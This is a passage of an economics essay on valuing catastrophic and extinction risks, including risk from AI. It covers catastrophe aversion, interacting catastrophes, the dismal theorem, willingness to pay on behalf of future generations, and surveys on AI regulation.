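Suppose that 80 million people, chosen at random from 8 billion, will certainly die, or instead that there is a 1% chance that all 8 billion die. In both cases each person has a 1% risk of death and the expected number of deaths is 80 million, so a calculation based on VSL gives the same answer. Someone who considers the 1% chance of extinction worse, even when counting only these deaths, is averse to catastrophe. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring a narrower spread of losses around the same average.

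One argument for catastrophe aversion is that survivors look after the injured, raise orphans and keep farms and hospitals running. As deaths mount, fewer people remain to do this, so each further death may do more harm than the last. People also dread some risks more than others. Hammitt notes that the VSL is plausibly higher for dangers that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable or poorly understood, and an AI takeover would seem all three to many people. But dread varies from person to person, and it isn't obvious that a government should spend more to save a life from a frightening danger than from a less frightening one.

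How bad each death is also depends on whether everyone dies together. A worker who dies in a fall leaves savings to a family, which makes death a little less bad from the worker's point of view. In an extinction nobody inherits, so people might pay more to avoid it. On the other hand, 80 million separate deaths would leave hundreds of millions of people grieving, while extinction would leave nobody to grieve. These effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from wage studies which is larger.

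In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. For example, a planner might have two ways to assign a dangerous repair. Under the first plan, one named worker certainly dies. Under the second, that worker and a colleague each have an independent 50% chance of dying. Both plans have an expected toll of one death, and sharing the risk seems fairer. But the shared plan has a 25% chance of killing both workers and a 25% chance of killing neither. A planner who considers only the number of deaths, and prefers less variation in that number, must therefore choose the first plan.

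Drawing lots to choose one victim would be fair and would not add any spread in the number of deaths. The planner in Keeney's argument sees no advantage in a draw, because exactly one person dies either way. The conflict therefore comes partly from counting deaths without considering who bore the risk. The conflict also does not settle the comparison between 80 million deaths and possible extinction, because everyone faces the same 1% risk in both.

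A different kind of equality, equality of outcomes, does favour the gamble on extinction, because everyone would share the same fate, whereas 80 million deaths would kill some people and spare others. Rheinberger and Treich explain that catastrophe aversion may conflict with concern for equity and for other people. Few would conclude that extinction is better because it is equal, so this is more a reason to doubt that equality of outcomes should decide such cases.

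Rheinberger and Treich also reviewed studies of people's attitudes to risks that threaten many lives, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. A plausible reason is that people hate to accept certain deaths when they could take a chance that nobody dies. But this evidence is hard to extend to extinction. Someone who is indifferent between one accident that kills a hundred people and a hundred accidents that each kill one may be assuming that society survives either way.

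Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, emphasises this difference in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). After extinction, nobody is left to rebuild. This is a good reason to count the lost future but a poor reason to raise the VSL of people now alive, and an analyst who does both could count the same loss twice. A simpler approach is to value present deaths equally in both cases and count the lost future separately.

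WTP can also differ between risks with the same expected number of deaths, for a reason that has no moral weight. Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk of death and must pay within a year. At $35,900 each, they would pay a total of about $3.6 million to remove the risk. If instead one of them, known in advance, faced certain death, the expected number of deaths would still be one, but that person could pay at most $56,000 out of the year's consumption.

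### Several catastrophes at once

Shulman and Thornley's programme covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a government should not value each catastrophe separately and add up the results. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen later unless people pay to avert them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Utility is −1 ÷ c, where c is consumption, and people pay a share of consumption both now and later.

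With consumption now equal to 1, total utility is −1 − 4 = −5 if people avert neither catastrophe. If they avert one, it is −1 − 2 = −3 before they pay. Giving up 40% of consumption lowers utility from −3 back to −5, so WTP to avert either catastrophe alone is 40%. Averting both gives −2 before payment, and WTP to avert both is 60%, less than the 80% that the two separate payments add up to.

If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test on their own. But people do best by averting only one:

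- Avert neither: −5
- Avert one: −3 ÷ 0.65 = −4.62
- Avert both: −2 ÷ 0.65² = −4.73

Once people have given up 35% of their consumption, giving up another 35% is a greater sacrifice. But the threat of a second catastrophe also makes averting the first more valuable. If people faced only one potential catastrophe, they would pay 33% to avert it instead of 40%, because they would be richer in the future and would miss the lost consumption less.

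In their full model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck convert the WTP for each project, w, and its cost, τ, into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here η plays the same role as Growiec and Prettner's θ: the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value. Benefits measured this way add up, while costs multiply. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 as well is worthwhile only if

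B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

For example, suppose that η is 3, that people would pay 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20% to avert the second, and that averting the second costs 10%. Then B₂ ÷ K₂ is about 2.4, far below the 6.25 it has to exceed. People should not avert the second catastrophe, even though the benefit of averting it looks twice as large as the cost.

Many small projects can cause the same problem. If each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should carry out about 17 of them when η is 2 and only six when η is 4. But a few projects that each cost a fraction of 1% of GDP hardly affect one another, so a government can judge a $10 billion AI safety programme on its own. It could not judge the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline this way, because spending that much would make each remaining dollar about 40% more valuable when η is 2.

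These catastrophes reduce consumption but leave everyone alive. Martin and Pindyck's 2019 paper adds pandemics that kill part of the population, and uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to convert the deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They estimate that people would give up more than 10% of their consumption, now and in the future, to avert major pandemics, partly because they also face the threat of economic disasters.

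Extinction risks also interact because removing one is worth more if the others are removed too. Suppose AI and a pandemic each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing the AI risk raises that chance by 25 percentage points, to 50%. Removing the pandemic risk as well raises it by another 50 points, to 100%. The second gain is larger because people benefit from avoiding one catastrophe only if they also survive the other. If both risks are 1%, this effect is negligible, and the limit on what people can afford matters more.

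### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more radical problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have limited evidence about extreme outcomes, so the probabilities they assign to them may shrink only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman's dismal theorem combines a fat tail with a utility function in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, so people today should be willing to give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption later.

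Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that future consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With the utility function that Hall and colleagues use, each step makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable but is only ten times less likely than the last. Probability times value is 1, then 10, then 100, so the sum grows without limit. If each step were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, the sum would settle at about 1.1.

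Weitzman recognised that an infinite WTP makes no sense as a policy, so he put a lower bound on consumption. He tied the bound to a "value of statistical civilization", the equivalent for humanity of the VSL for one person. The greater this value, the lower the bound and the higher the WTP. The answer depends almost entirely on this value, which nobody has measured. In the example above, a bound at a hundredth of today's consumption makes the sum about 12, while a bound at a thousandth makes it about 122.

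William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the best-known climate models, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach ruin. Robert Pindyck argued in a 2011 article that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to be unlimited, and that once it has a maximum, expected losses are finite whatever the shape of the tail. Depending on that maximum, a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one, because the amount worth spending depends on the whole distribution of outcomes.

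Pindyck's objection is convincing, because without a bound the utility function makes near-starvation infinitely worse than anything people experience now, and potentially far worse than being dead. An infinite WTP would also not help a government decide which danger to tackle first. If AI, pandemics and climate change all had fat tails, each would justify spending everything.

Choosing the right bound is still difficult. Martin and Pindyck explain that economists often add a constant to the utility function so that utility is zero at death. Hall and colleagues use such a constant. They value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so utility reaches zero when consumption falls to one-seventh of the American average, or about $6,400 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and very few of them would say that their lives are no better than death. The function may work well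 for modest sacrifices by Americans, but it is much less reliable for the extreme sacrifices in the bottom rows of the table.

Extinction does not raise Weitzman's problem for people now alive, because each of them can lose only one life, and the VSL gives that loss a finite value. Not knowing the probability does not change this. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% can use the average, about 5%. Leigh notes that Jones's case for spending does not rely on the dismal theorem. An analyst would have to count more than the lives of existing people to reach an unlimited loss from extinction.

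## Whether present people's willingness to pay can stand in for future people

An appraisal could include a future-generations term, a separate entry for the welfare of people not yet born. One argument holds that this is unnecessary:

1. People now alive care about their descendants and about humanity's future.
2. This care raises what they would pay to prevent extinction.
3. Their WTP therefore already contains future people's interests, and a separate term would count those interests twice.

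The first premise is true of many people. Leigh observed in an Australian Treasury lecture that citizens talk about being good ancestors and parents dream about the lives of their great-great-grandchildren. But most people care far more about relatives they know than about strangers in 2500. Wanting whoever is born to live well is also different from wanting more people to be born, and extinction prevents births.

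The second premise is false for most of the numbers that appraisals use. A roofer who accepts a more dangerous site for an extra $1,000 a year may be considering that his children could lose a parent, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) may include some concern for families. But his death would not end humanity, so his wage doesn't measure what he would pay to keep humanity going. Safety purchases don't measure this either.

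Jones therefore has to add future generations separately. When he gives modest weight to a future population as large as today's, average spending in his simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP. The mismatch of units in his model probably inflates both numbers.

If a survey asked directly about extinction, the answers might include concern for later generations. Whether an analyst should add that concern to everyone's WTP for their own safety depends on what kind of concern it is.

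### Altruism and double counting

The economists Theodore Bergstrom and Michael Jones-Lee worked out when altruistic payments should count in a cost-benefit analysis. The answer depends on whether people care about another person's welfare as that person sees it, or specifically about that person's safety.

Suppose Ben lives beside a river and would pay $100 for a wall that lowers his risk of drowning. Ann lives on a hill, so the wall doesn't protect her, but she cares about Ben's welfare as he sees it. A gain worth $1 to Ben is worth 50 cents to her, so she would pay $50 for him to have the wall free of charge. Adding her $50 to his $100 gives $150.

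If the wall costs $120, it seems to pass the test. But suppose Ann pays an amount a and Ben pays the rest:

- Ben's net gain = 100 − (120 − a) = a − 20
- Ann's net gain = 0.5 × (a − 20) − a = −10 − 0.5a

Ben comes out ahead only if Ann pays more than $20, and Ann is worse off however much she pays. They should not build the wall, and they could have seen this by comparing its cost with Ben's own $100. The $150 total is too high because it includes Ann's pleasure at Ben's protection but leaves out her regret at what he pays. Bergstrom showed that, under fairly general conditions, this kind of altruism doesn't change which safety projects are worth building.

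Now suppose Ann doesn't mind what Ben spends and only wants him not to drown. The wall is worth $50 to her whoever pays for it. If she pays $40 and Ben pays $80, she gains $10 and he gains $20, so the $150 total is correct. Jones-Lee found that an analyst should add altruistic WTP in full only when people care exclusively about others' safety. A mother who insists on a cycle helmet for her son when he would rather have a new phone is closer to this kind of altruism. Most people probably have some of both attitudes, in which case part of their altruistic WTP counts.

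### When the other person cannot pay

If Ben will not be born until 2150, however, Ann has to pay for the whole wall. Her $50 then counts whichever kind of altruist she is, because there is no cost to Ben for her to care about. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that the usual worry about double counting does not apply to goods that mainly help later generations, because future people will not have to pay for what we fund now.

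This is true if present taxpayers pay the whole cost. But a government can borrow the money, and safety rules that delay useful technology also leave later people worse off. If Ann's government leaves Ben with $70 of debt for the wall, his net gain is only $30. If Ann cares about his welfare as he sees it, she would then value the project at $15.

Suppose instead that there is no debt and the wall costs $70. If Ben could pay, he would buy it, since it is worth $100 to him. If only Ann can pay, nobody builds it, because she will pay at most $50. If she stopped caring about Ben, she would pay nothing, but the wall would still be worth $100 to him.

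The third premise is therefore wrong even when altruistic payments are included. Ann's WTP measures her concern for Ben, which may be much smaller or larger than his own stake. Ten people like Ann would together pay $500 to give Ben $100 worth of safety. With extinction, each person now alive might have to stand in for thousands or millions of later people. An appraisal that includes both Ann's concern and a separate estimate of Ben's interests should check for overlap, but it can't use her concern in place of that estimate.

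Analysts already use parents' payments to value the safety of young children. Parents know their children and can see what an injury does to them, so this is easier to defend than using today's taxpayers' payments to value the safety of people born in 2150, about whom taxpayers have no such knowledge.

### The missing market

People who live near a polluting factory can bargain with its owner, sue for damages, buy insurance or vote for stricter rules. Leigh points out that people not yet born can do none of these things, and cannot compensate us for protecting them. They have no market in which to reveal their WTP for survival. He calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it do not exist yet.

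Leigh writes the problem as

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

where M is the effort people put into reducing the risk. The marginal social benefit (MSB) of a little more effort exceeds the marginal private benefit (MPB) to whoever makes it. Part of the gap arises between people now alive, because a country that pays for safety also protects other countries. Leigh says that the part due to future generations arises only if we give moral weight to their wellbeing. For him this includes counting extra happy lives as a gain, which many people reject.

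Government debt partly replaces the missing market between present and future people, since it lets present people pass costs on to later taxpayers. But those taxpayers don't agree to the price, and nobody can observe what they would have been willing to pay.

The compensation test, which asks whether the winners could compensate the losers, is hard to apply to future people. Suppose a company profits from an AI system that might leave people in 2100 alive but without control of their future. The winners could in principle set money aside for them. At a 3% return, $1 billion would grow to about $9.2 billion in 75 years. An AI that ran the world might take the fund, and money might not make up for lost freedom, but we can still ask what compensation those people would accept.

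If the system instead kills everyone, there is nobody in 2100 to receive the fund. People who never exist have no income to pay from and no earlier level of welfare to restore, so neither their WTP nor their WTA has a clear meaning. An analyst who applies the test mechanically would enter zero for them, whether extinction prevented a thousand lives or a trillion.

Some philosophers would accept the zero because they hold that nobody is harmed by never being born. That position in population ethics needs its own argument, which the compensation test does not provide.

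### Consumers and citizens

People may endorse things as citizens that they would never buy as consumers. Someone who always chooses the cheapest flight might vote for a tax on air travel. This need not be hypocritical, because one person's restraint barely affects emissions, while a tax makes everyone contribute. Voters may also consider what the country ought to do rather than what they would most enjoy buying.

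Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include some of these civic attitudes. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose welfare when others disregard their moral commitments, and that people's WTP to uphold those commitments best measures that loss. Shulman and Thornley call this WTP altruistic willingness to pay.

US agencies and courts have already considered the value people place on things they do not use themselves. In a 2010 rule on disabled access, the Department of Justice considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. It noted that even a few pennies each would make the benefits exceed the costs. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a method of assessing environmental damage because it left out the value people place on knowing that pristine wilderness exists.

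Shulman and Thornley reply to the objection that people who care about future generations should give to charity. They argue that many would contribute only if they could be sure that others were contributing too, which a government can arrange through taxes. This is a good reason to ask people about a tax that everyone would pay. It also means small donations to a cause don't show that people care little about it.

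Converting a citizen's judgement into WTP still changes it. If one billionaire would pay $1 million for a project and 1,000 poorer people would each pay $5 to stop it, the project passes a WTP test by $995,000 but loses a referendum by 1,000 votes to one. A citizen who thinks that no government may gamble with humanity's survival might also be unable to express this as a sum of money. Voting has a weakness too, since a voter can support a project without considering its cost.

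### When present people might prefer the gamble

Relying on present people's willingness to pay would do little harm if they and later generations wanted the same policies. Both benefit from research that makes AI safer. But they may disagree about how long to wait for advanced AI, because it might save people who would otherwise die soon.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In the simplest model, set out in his 2023 working paper, AI raises consumption by g a year and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

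value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ

The left side is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, the θ in Growiec and Prettner's model:

| θ | Years of use | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
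|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the right side falls to 5 and society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", so the table mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to δ.

The number of people and the discount rate cancel out of the rule because, in this model, the lives lost to extinction and the gains from growth both extend to everyone who would ever live. Giving later generations more weight therefore increases the losses and the gains equally.

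Jones then considers an AI that also cures diseases. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, explains that this version includes people born later and lets society discount their welfare at a different rate from the one individuals apply to their own futures. If θ is 3 and AI only makes people richer, Jones finds that society should accept an extinction risk of at most about 2%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%. As Jones puts it, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Another decade of life also adds much more to a rich person's welfare than a fourth television does.

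A number like 25% could come from a short calculation. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts future welfare by another 1%. Remaining life is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of present welfare. If AI halved the death rate, this would rise to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 66.7 years. A one-time gamble on AI is then worth taking if its chance of killing the person is below 1 − 50 ÷ 66.7 = 25%. This ignores any gain in income.

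Jones reports that the result holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero, which gives later generations full weight. It therefore doesn't depend on present people gambling with the future for their own benefit. The reason is probably that later generations in his model live longer too. If a successful AI makes every present and future life a third better, a 75% chance of that future is worth as much as a certain future without AI.

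That comparison leaves out the option of waiting to use AI until it is safer. People alive today may die during the wait, while later generations would lose only a few years of benefits at the start of a much longer future.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies the question from the standpoint of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as

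(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

so they gain from any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the threshold drops to 33%.

When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay for existing people in Bostrom's models is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In several versions he recommends moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers study it. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

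Bostrom's life expectancies can be used to compare the interests of present and future people directly. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that waiting 30 years cuts this to 5%:

- **Launch now:** people now alive can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years.
- **Wait 30 years:** with a constant death rate, about 47% of them survive until the launch. Counting the years they live before it, they can expect about 650 more years on average.

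People now alive do much better if the launch is immediate. But waiting raises the chance of existing from 80% to 95% for people who would be born centuries later. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, the delay takes up only 0.3% of that time. This comparison depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI instead adds only 20 years of life, people now alive can expect about 48 more years whether or not the launch is delayed.

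Bostrom thinks that preferences based on concern for relatives roughly cancel out, since an old person might accept a delay for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might want a faster launch to save a parent. Concern for people not yet born would favour waiting, but he deliberately leaves it out. In a note introducing an online version of the paper, he says that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but put it aside because the paper was already long. In 2003 he had argued that, from a standpoint that includes all possible future people, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

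Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. But counting later generations does not always favour a delay. In most of the cases Houlden tried, a six-month pause that made AI 5% or 10% less dangerous lowered total welfare, because the pause postponed the benefits and his model discounts later welfare.

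Many people now alive would reject Bostrom's gamble. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" and worries that the race towards superintelligence could kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom expects few people to accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and immediate death. He allows for this with a utility function in which each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, which makes the best delays somewhat longer. He says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

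The conflict is still a serious problem for the substitution argument. Present people's WTP for safety research is positive and at worst too small, but their WTP for a delay may be negative. A 75-year-old with heart disease, for example, might pay to prevent a delay that would benefit every later generation. An analyst who used this person's WTP to represent future people would count future people as opponents of a policy that protects them.

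### Leaving the decision to present citizens

Shulman and Thornley accept that present people's willingness to pay leaves out much of what matters to future generations, but they think governments should follow it anyway. This is mainly because they believe a democracy could not sustain a policy based on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

Such a policy would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might raise consumption taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or maintain underground colonies whose residents never meet outsiders. Tight restrictions on technology could also delay cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government that tried this would lose most citizens' support. They also see clear moral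 objections to imposing a policy that people would reject.

Instead, they propose an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that also counts what citizens would pay for the sake of future generations. This addition matters most for refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save few people now alive, so they look like a poor investment if only those lives count. But if Americans would each contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. People who want more spending can try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about future generations.

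Shulman and Thornley argue that this compromise would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy would. The most effective measures, such as AI safety research and better detection of pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but halving the other as well removes only another 0.25 points.

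The example does not support "almost as much" very well, since the second measure still removes half of the remaining risk. Whether this reduction is worth the cost depends on the value of what would be lost, which present people's WTP does not settle. The claim is also more convincing for spending on safety than for the timing of AI. If a longer delay would greatly reduce the risk but present people would not accept it, the compromise could leave a lot of avoidable risk.

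Shulman and Thornley also ask people who care strongly about the long-term future to commit to the compromise and not lobby privately for more. They think that citizens who fear heavy sacrifices may otherwise shut these people out of politics, which would leave both present and future generations worse off. This is a sensible account of how to get safety measures adopted, but it doesn't show that citizens' WTP is the right measure of what future people stand to lose.

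The main objection is that the compromise makes future people depend on the generosity of present people. If Americans would pay 50 cents a year instead of $5, the budget for refuges would fall from $1.65 billion to $165 million, although the refuges would be just as useful to later generations. Shulman and Thornley could reply that someone alive today has to decide anyway, and that voters are safer than a small group claiming to speak for the future. But voters can decide without using their own WTP as the estimate of what future people would lose. An appraisal could include a separate estimate of that loss, and voters could choose how much weight to give it.

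## What surveys, markets and budgets reveal

Researchers have tried to measure how much people care about later generations using surveys, the prices of assets that last for centuries, and spending by governments and donors. Most of this evidence is about pollution, property or bonds, and very little is about AI.

### Lives now and lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, telephoned more than 3,000 US households and described two pollution programmes with the same cost. In a typical version, one would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years, and there was money for only one. A second question changed the number of later lives. Other households heard about delays between 5 and 100 years. From these choices, the researchers estimated how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today:

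| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | about 45 | 3.8% |

Many people held far stronger views than the median respondent. 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people 100 years from now. At the other extreme, about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people, and some of them mentioned a responsibility to future generations.

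The reasons respondents gave make it harder to read the 45-to-1 ratio as near-indifference to future people. Interviewers in the Washington, D.C. area asked people who had chosen the present programme both times why they did so. About 31% said better technology would save future people anyway, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Both answers are predictions, and someone who expects doctors to cure pollution-related cancers by 2090 may care about a death in 2090 as much as a death today. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like impatience. Only 6.5% said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

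Parents of children under 18 discounted lives 25 or more years away more steeply than other people did, by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Cropper and colleagues suggest that this is because parents want to protect their children while they are still children. The finding fits poorly with the expectation that parental love extends to later generations.

The researchers concede that a phone call of 12 to 15 minutes is an imperfect way to ask about such hard choices, and the 100-year estimate comes from only 442 people in Maryland. Frederick (2003) raised a more serious problem in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*. He gave 401 people different versions of the question and found that the apparent discount on future lives varied widely between versions, partly because some versions prompted people to think about uncertainty and others discouraged it. Many versions showed no preference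 for current generations.

People choosing between two government programmes may wonder whether the later one will still be necessary. They have less reason to think about future cures when asked whether a death in 100 years is as bad as a death this year. Frederick's sample was small, but enough to show that the 45-to-1 ratio is not a stable measure of how much people value future lives.

These surveys also concern people who will be born whatever happens, so the answers don't show how much respondents would mind an end to births.

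### How bad extinction seems

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied attitudes to extinction itself in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), surveying about 2,500 people drawn from the British and American public and from British students. Adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, they asked respondents to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all respondents ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

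Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction ends the human future. In the basic version of the question, only about a quarter of British respondents agreed with him. The rest said the first difference was greater, as would an analyst who counts only deaths, because in a population of 8 billion the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion.

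The share who agreed with Parfit rose to about half when the researchers told people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they said that humanity would otherwise go on to a very good future. So most people don't think of the lost future unprompted, but many give it great weight when somebody mentions it. Participants only judged how bad the outcomes were, though, and didn't have to give up anything to prevent them.

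*Public opinion about existential risk* describes an online survey of 395 Americans that is limited by the same difficulty. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. Respondents tended to want the government to give prevention a higher priority than it does now. The sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so it does not represent the country.

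### Surveys about AI

No published survey appears to have asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risk from AI. The available estimates come from models. Growiec and Prettner, for example, calculate that removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth at least 70% of yearly consumption, a result that follows from the utility function they chose.

Surveys about AI regulation are much more common. In the largest recent one, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or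 technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This gap was about four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and statistically uncertain in China. It was also stronger among people who see AI as risky or unpredictable.

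The 12 points understate the preference a little because in about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim and it could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time.

These choices can't be converted into WTP because none of the proposals had a price. In a choice experiment, researchers calculate WTP by comparing the effect of a feature with the effect of its cost. Suppose the proposals had also come with a yearly tax, and each extra $100 of tax had made people 6 points less likely to choose a proposal. An aim that added 12 points would then be worth

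(12 ÷ 6) × $100 = $200 a year

If each $100 had instead reduced the share of people choosing an option by 24 points, the same 12 points would be worth only $50. Lundgren and Tallberg designed their experiment to compare kinds of regulation, so it did not need a price. Their safety option covered harms such as unfair surveillance and the loss of human control over weapons, but not extinction.

Organisations that campaign for AI regulation have published polls with larger majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of 1,007 likely US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 8% preferred no regulation. The institute advocates such standards, chose the questions and recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Respondents preferred a temporary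 ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The statement did not mention how long people would have to wait or which medical advances they might miss, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Bostrom's calculation that people now alive would usually lose from a long delay. Fathom's *AI Governance*, another US survey, came a little closer to measuring willingness to pay by asking about measures with a stated drawback, such as checking AI systems "even if it slows innovation". A respondent who accepts that phrase may be thinking of a delay of a month or of ten years.

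Support may also be broad but weak. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. In their earlier survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they measured which messages move people. But someone could find a message about extinction unpleasant and still vote for a tax to prevent it.

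### Asking for a payment

Kopp and Portney (1997), in *Mock Referenda for Intergenerational Decision-making*, proposed a format that could fill this gap. They thought the usual method, in which analysts estimate damages year by year and discount them, works for effects over the next 30 or 40 years but becomes almost intractable over centuries. In a mock referendum, researchers would tell a sample of citizens what a policy would cost each household and how it would probably affect later generations, then ask them to vote on it. This is a form of contingent valuation, so researchers could estimate WTP by varying the cost between households. They wouldn't have to choose a discount rate, because each voter would decide how much the distant effects matter.

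Kopp and Portney made this proposal with climate policy in mind. For AI, it could provide data on how much people today care about later generations, in place of guesses. Half the sample might vote on a programme that prevents a catastrophe with survivors, and the other half on one that prevents extinction, with the number of expected deaths the same in both scenarios. If the second group would pay more, the difference would be a rough measure of what people would pay for humanity to continue.

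Hypothetical bias, the tendency to promise more in a survey than one would really pay, could inflate the result. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies that compared stated and real payments for the same goods. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, and in some studies the ratio was many times larger. If a household says it would pay $270 a year for AI safety, correcting by the median ratio gives $200. But that ratio comes from goods that researchers could sell or collect donations for, and nobody can run the same check on preventing extinction.

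Insensitivity to scale means that the amount people say they would pay barely changes with the size of the benefit. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. People seem to have valued the idea of saving birds, regardless of how many would be saved.

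With AI, the same habit would let an analyst get nearly any VSL by choosing the size of the risk reduction to ask about. Suppose one respondent would pay $50 to lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, and another would pay $50 to lower it from 1% to 0.5%. The first answer implies a VSL of $50,000 and the second $10,000. Cropper's results give a related reason for caution. People responded sensibly to moderate changes in the number of lives, but for nearly half of them, saving even 7,000 lives later did not outweigh saving 100 now.

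Survey researchers have ways to reduce these problems. In 1992 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel of social scientists to judge whether such surveys could measure environmental damage. The panel issued guidelines for designing and analysing the surveys, as Carson, Hanemann and colleagues explain in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*. A good AI survey would ask different people about different sizes of risk reduction and report whether the amounts they would pay rise accordingly. It would also let respondents decline to vote, because many people have no settled view on the subject.

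### Property that lasts for centuries

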